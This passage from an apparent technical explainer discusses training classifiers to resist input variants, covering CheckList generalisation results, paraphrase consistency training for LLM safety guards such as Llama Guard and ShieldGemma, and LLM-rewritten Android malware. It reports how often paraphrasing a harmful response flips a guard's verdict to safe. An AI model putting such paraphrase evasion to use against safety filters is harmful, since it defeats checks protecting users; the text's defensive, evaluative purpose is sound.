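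Robustness to one kind of change also doesn't reliably predict robustness to another. UniXcoder lost more accuracy than any of the other five models on CodeXGLUE, but in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) it lost only 0.1% on average under four rewrites of branches, loops and comparisons.

### How far the gains reach

Luz de Araujo and Roth measured how quickly the benefit fades as test inputs become less like the training variants. They trained BERT models on a mix of ordinary training data and CheckList's test suites for three tasks, holding out progressively larger parts of each suite. A single test might cover the negation of positive statements, while a capability includes all the tests about negation. The table gives the harmonic mean of the suite's pass rate and ordinary held-out accuracy, so a model must do well on both to get a high score.

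| Suite data in training | Tested on | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole suite | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| All tests | New examples of the same tests | 94.2 | 94.0 | 91.4 |
| All but one test | The missing test | 91.0 | 77.9 | 66.5 |
| All but one capability | The missing capability | 80.1 | 72.6 | 64.4 |

(The last two rows average over many training runs, each with a different part missing.)

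For sentiment, a good part of the gain carried over to capabilities left out of the training suite. For the other two tasks, training on the suite made models slightly worse on the capabilities it left out. A developer who looked only at new examples of the same tests would have seen scores above 90 on all three tasks.

After ordinary training, further training on the suite alone cut the reading model's exact-match accuracy on ordinary questions from 84.6% to 3.8%, though its combined score implies that it still passed about 90% of the suite's tests. Mixing in ordinary data prevented this collapse. Luz de Araujo and Roth also tried seven techniques meant to improve generalisation, including Kumar and colleagues' method of training the output layer first, but none was best across all tasks and scores.

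### Paraphrase training for guard models

Consistency training had a more encouraging result with guard models. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos studied guards that score how likely a chatbot's response is to be safe. They used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to write responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, and then to paraphrase those responses. The same model judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. Each original response and the paraphrases that passed form a paraphrase set.

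The table shows how often at least one paraphrase moved a response across the 0.5 threshold, grouped by the guard's score for the original.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
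| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

In the first column, a guard that was confident a response was unsafe often called some paraphrase of it safe. These rates may be based on only a few dozen responses or fewer, since rates such as 35.7% and 53.1% match small fractions like 5/14 and 17/32. The bins seem to differ enormously in size, because a rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 responses.

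To train a guard, Pinneri and Louizos choose one target score $\hat p$ for each paraphrase set and move all $n$ scores $p_i$ toward it by minimising

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i - \hat p|$$

The target comes from the guard's own scores, with no human labels. The mean and the median are obvious choices. The paper's alternative, the skew-aware target, takes three steps:

1. Convert each score to log-odds, $z_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$.
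2. Use the quartiles of the log-odds to measure whether the scores have a longer tail toward "safe" or toward "unsafe".
3. If the tail points toward "safe", set the target at the 25th percentile. If it points toward "unsafe", use the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, use a slightly cautious value such as the 40th.

Suppose a guard gives five versions of a response the scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The mean is 0.51, so training on the mean would push all five to the "safe" side of the threshold, although the guard classified three of them as unsafe. The median is 0.40 and the tail extends toward "safe", so the skew-aware target is 0.20.

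| Target | Flip rate in the ambiguous bin, larger guards | Same, smaller guards | Relative change in accuracy, larger guards | Same, smaller guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.8% | 3.2% | −0.7% | −1.3% |
| Median | 30.6% | 12.0% | −0.6% | −1.5% |
| Skew-aware | 28.7% | 31.7% | +2.8% | +2.4% |

The accuracies come from BeaverTails, a separate benchmark with human labels. Judged by flips alone, the mean would look clearly best. Pinneri and Louizos found that it appeared to reduce flips by raising scores in general, so much that some guards no longer rated any response confidently unsafe. If every score is far above 0.5, paraphrasing a response never changes its label, but the guard misses harmful responses in every wording. They don't explain why the scores rose rather than fell. One possible reason is that most responses already scored as safe, so a general upward shift reduced the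 loss on most of the training data.

The skew-aware target isn't always cautious either. For scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, the tail is on the "unsafe" side and the target is 0.80. If the response is harmful, training toward that target would erase the two correct verdicts, 0.05 and 0.10.

With the skew-aware target, average flip rates fell by about 58%, and accuracy rose for five of the six guards. The average accuracy gain was 2.5% in relative terms, or about 1.6 percentage points. The two ShieldGemma guards remained below 50% accuracy.

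The flip rates are harder to interpret, because each guard's scores determine which bin a response falls into, and training changes those scores. In the same paper, temperature scaling, which scales all the log-odds by the same factor, cut ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous bin from 50% to 3%. It can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so the same flips must still have occurred, but in other bins. The 58% figure also gives the three bins equal weight, whatever their size. Computing one flip rate over a fixed set of responses would have avoided both problems.

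Another weakness is that the paraphrases may not preserve meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs the judge accepted were close in meaning according to human ratings. Requiring very high confidence raised this to 92%, but the judge then accepted only 6.5% of the close pairs. One published pair turns "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" into "They should go back to their own country". The second sounds more hostile, so a guard may well be right to score it lower, but training shrank the difference between the two scores.

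### The unseen styles

Pinneri and Louizos tested four styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic, and pirate talk. Their results are more mixed than their claim that the gains carry over to such styles. The table gives flip rates before and after training.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
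| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

Fourteen of the 18 flip rates fell and four rose. Three of the four increases were in the confidently safe bin, for both Llama Guards and the larger Granite Guardian. That bin probably holds most of the responses, so the total number of flips may have risen for these three models. ShieldGemma and the smaller Granite Guardian improved in every bin.

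The gains were also smaller on the unseen styles than on ordinary paraphrases. Averaged over the six guards, the flip rate in the ambiguous bin fell from about 56% to 30% on ordinary paraphrases and from 85% to 70% on the unseen styles. Some robustness transferred, which is more than Risse and Böhme found for code. But these styles are still rewordings of a response, and the experiment doesn't cover encodings, translations or added context.

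### Malware rewritten by a language model

Language models can also produce more diverse code variants for training than simple rules can. Tran, Dahle and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* with classifiers that assign Android malware to its family. The classifier receives a graph of the app, where each node is a function and each link is a call between functions.

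Qwen2.5-Coder-7B either rewrote single functions or reorganised clusters of functions, which also changed the graph. To save computing time, it altered only the most important parts of each app, chosen from the shape of the graph or from the functions that most influenced the classifier. A different model, Phi-4-Mini, then rewrote 100 training apps and 100 test apps to simulate an attack. The table shows the accuracy of one type of classifier, which was about 95% accurate on ordinary test apps.

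| Augmentation | Newer variants of real malware | Rewritten training apps | Rewritten test apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 48% | 34% |
| Deleting random functions | 58.5% | 63% | 39% |
| Adding noise to every function's representation | 61.9% | 72% | 43% |
| Rewriting single functions | 62.0% | 67% | 43% |
| Reorganising clusters that influence the classifier | 64.4% | 70% | 44% |

The headline gain of up to 10 points is the rise from 34% to 44% in the last column, which compares the best of several methods with no augmentation. That method beat random deletion by 5 points. With 100 apps, the standard error of a difference between two such rates is about 7 points if we treat them as separate samples. Adding random noise, which needs no language model, did almost as well as reorganising clusters. So the experiment is better evidence for augmentation in general than for refactoring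 by a language model. The best classifier still got more than half of the rewritten test apps wrong.

The prompts included instructions to preserve the code's behaviour, but Tran and colleagues never ran the rewritten code to check that it did, and they say the instructions don't guarantee equivalence. They also don't claim that the gain extends to every rewriting attack.

Accuracy was much higher on rewritten training apps than on rewritten test apps, by 26 points for the best classifier. Augmentation evidently taught the classifiers, in part, to recognise particular apps in a new form. A developer who tested on fresh rewrites of training examples would have overestimated the benefit.

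### Splitting the transformations

A developer who trains on variants needs to split the transformations as well as the seeds between training and testing. Otherwise the suite's variants come from the same source as the training data, and the suite has the same fault as the held-out test. A high score then shows only that the classifier handles new examples of transformations it was trained on.

The split should put whole families of related transformations in the same part. If inserting one kind of comment is in training and inserting another is in the test, the result says little about unfamiliar changes. For the shop's refund classifier, the split might look like this:

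| Part | Label stays the same | Label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Swapped letters, lower case, different product | Negated request, added "Please refund me" |
| Development | Greeting, quoted reply, unrelated sentence | "Refund" changed to "replacement" |
| Test | Reworded request, Spanish translation | Thanks for a past refund |

Each seed and all its variants also stay in one part. The developer uses the development families to choose settings, such as the weight $\lambda$ or the number of variants per example, and runs the test families once at the end. Also scoring the training families on new seeds shows how much of the improvement is specific to those families.

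The shop presumably wants its classifier to handle Spanish, so it may not want to leave that family out of the final training. It can instead train once without each family, testing each time on the one left out, and then train the final classifier on all of them. The average result on the left-out families estimates how well this way of training handles an unfamiliar family. That estimate is probably optimistic for attacks, because attackers look for forms the developer didn't think of, and these may differ more from the listed families than those families differ from one another.

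If the developer trains on a test family that exposed a failure, that family no longer tests generalisation. It is still worth keeping as a regression test, which checks that later versions of the classifier haven't lost the ability to handle those variants. To measure generalisation again, the developer needs a new family, ideally from someone who hasn't seen the training transformations.
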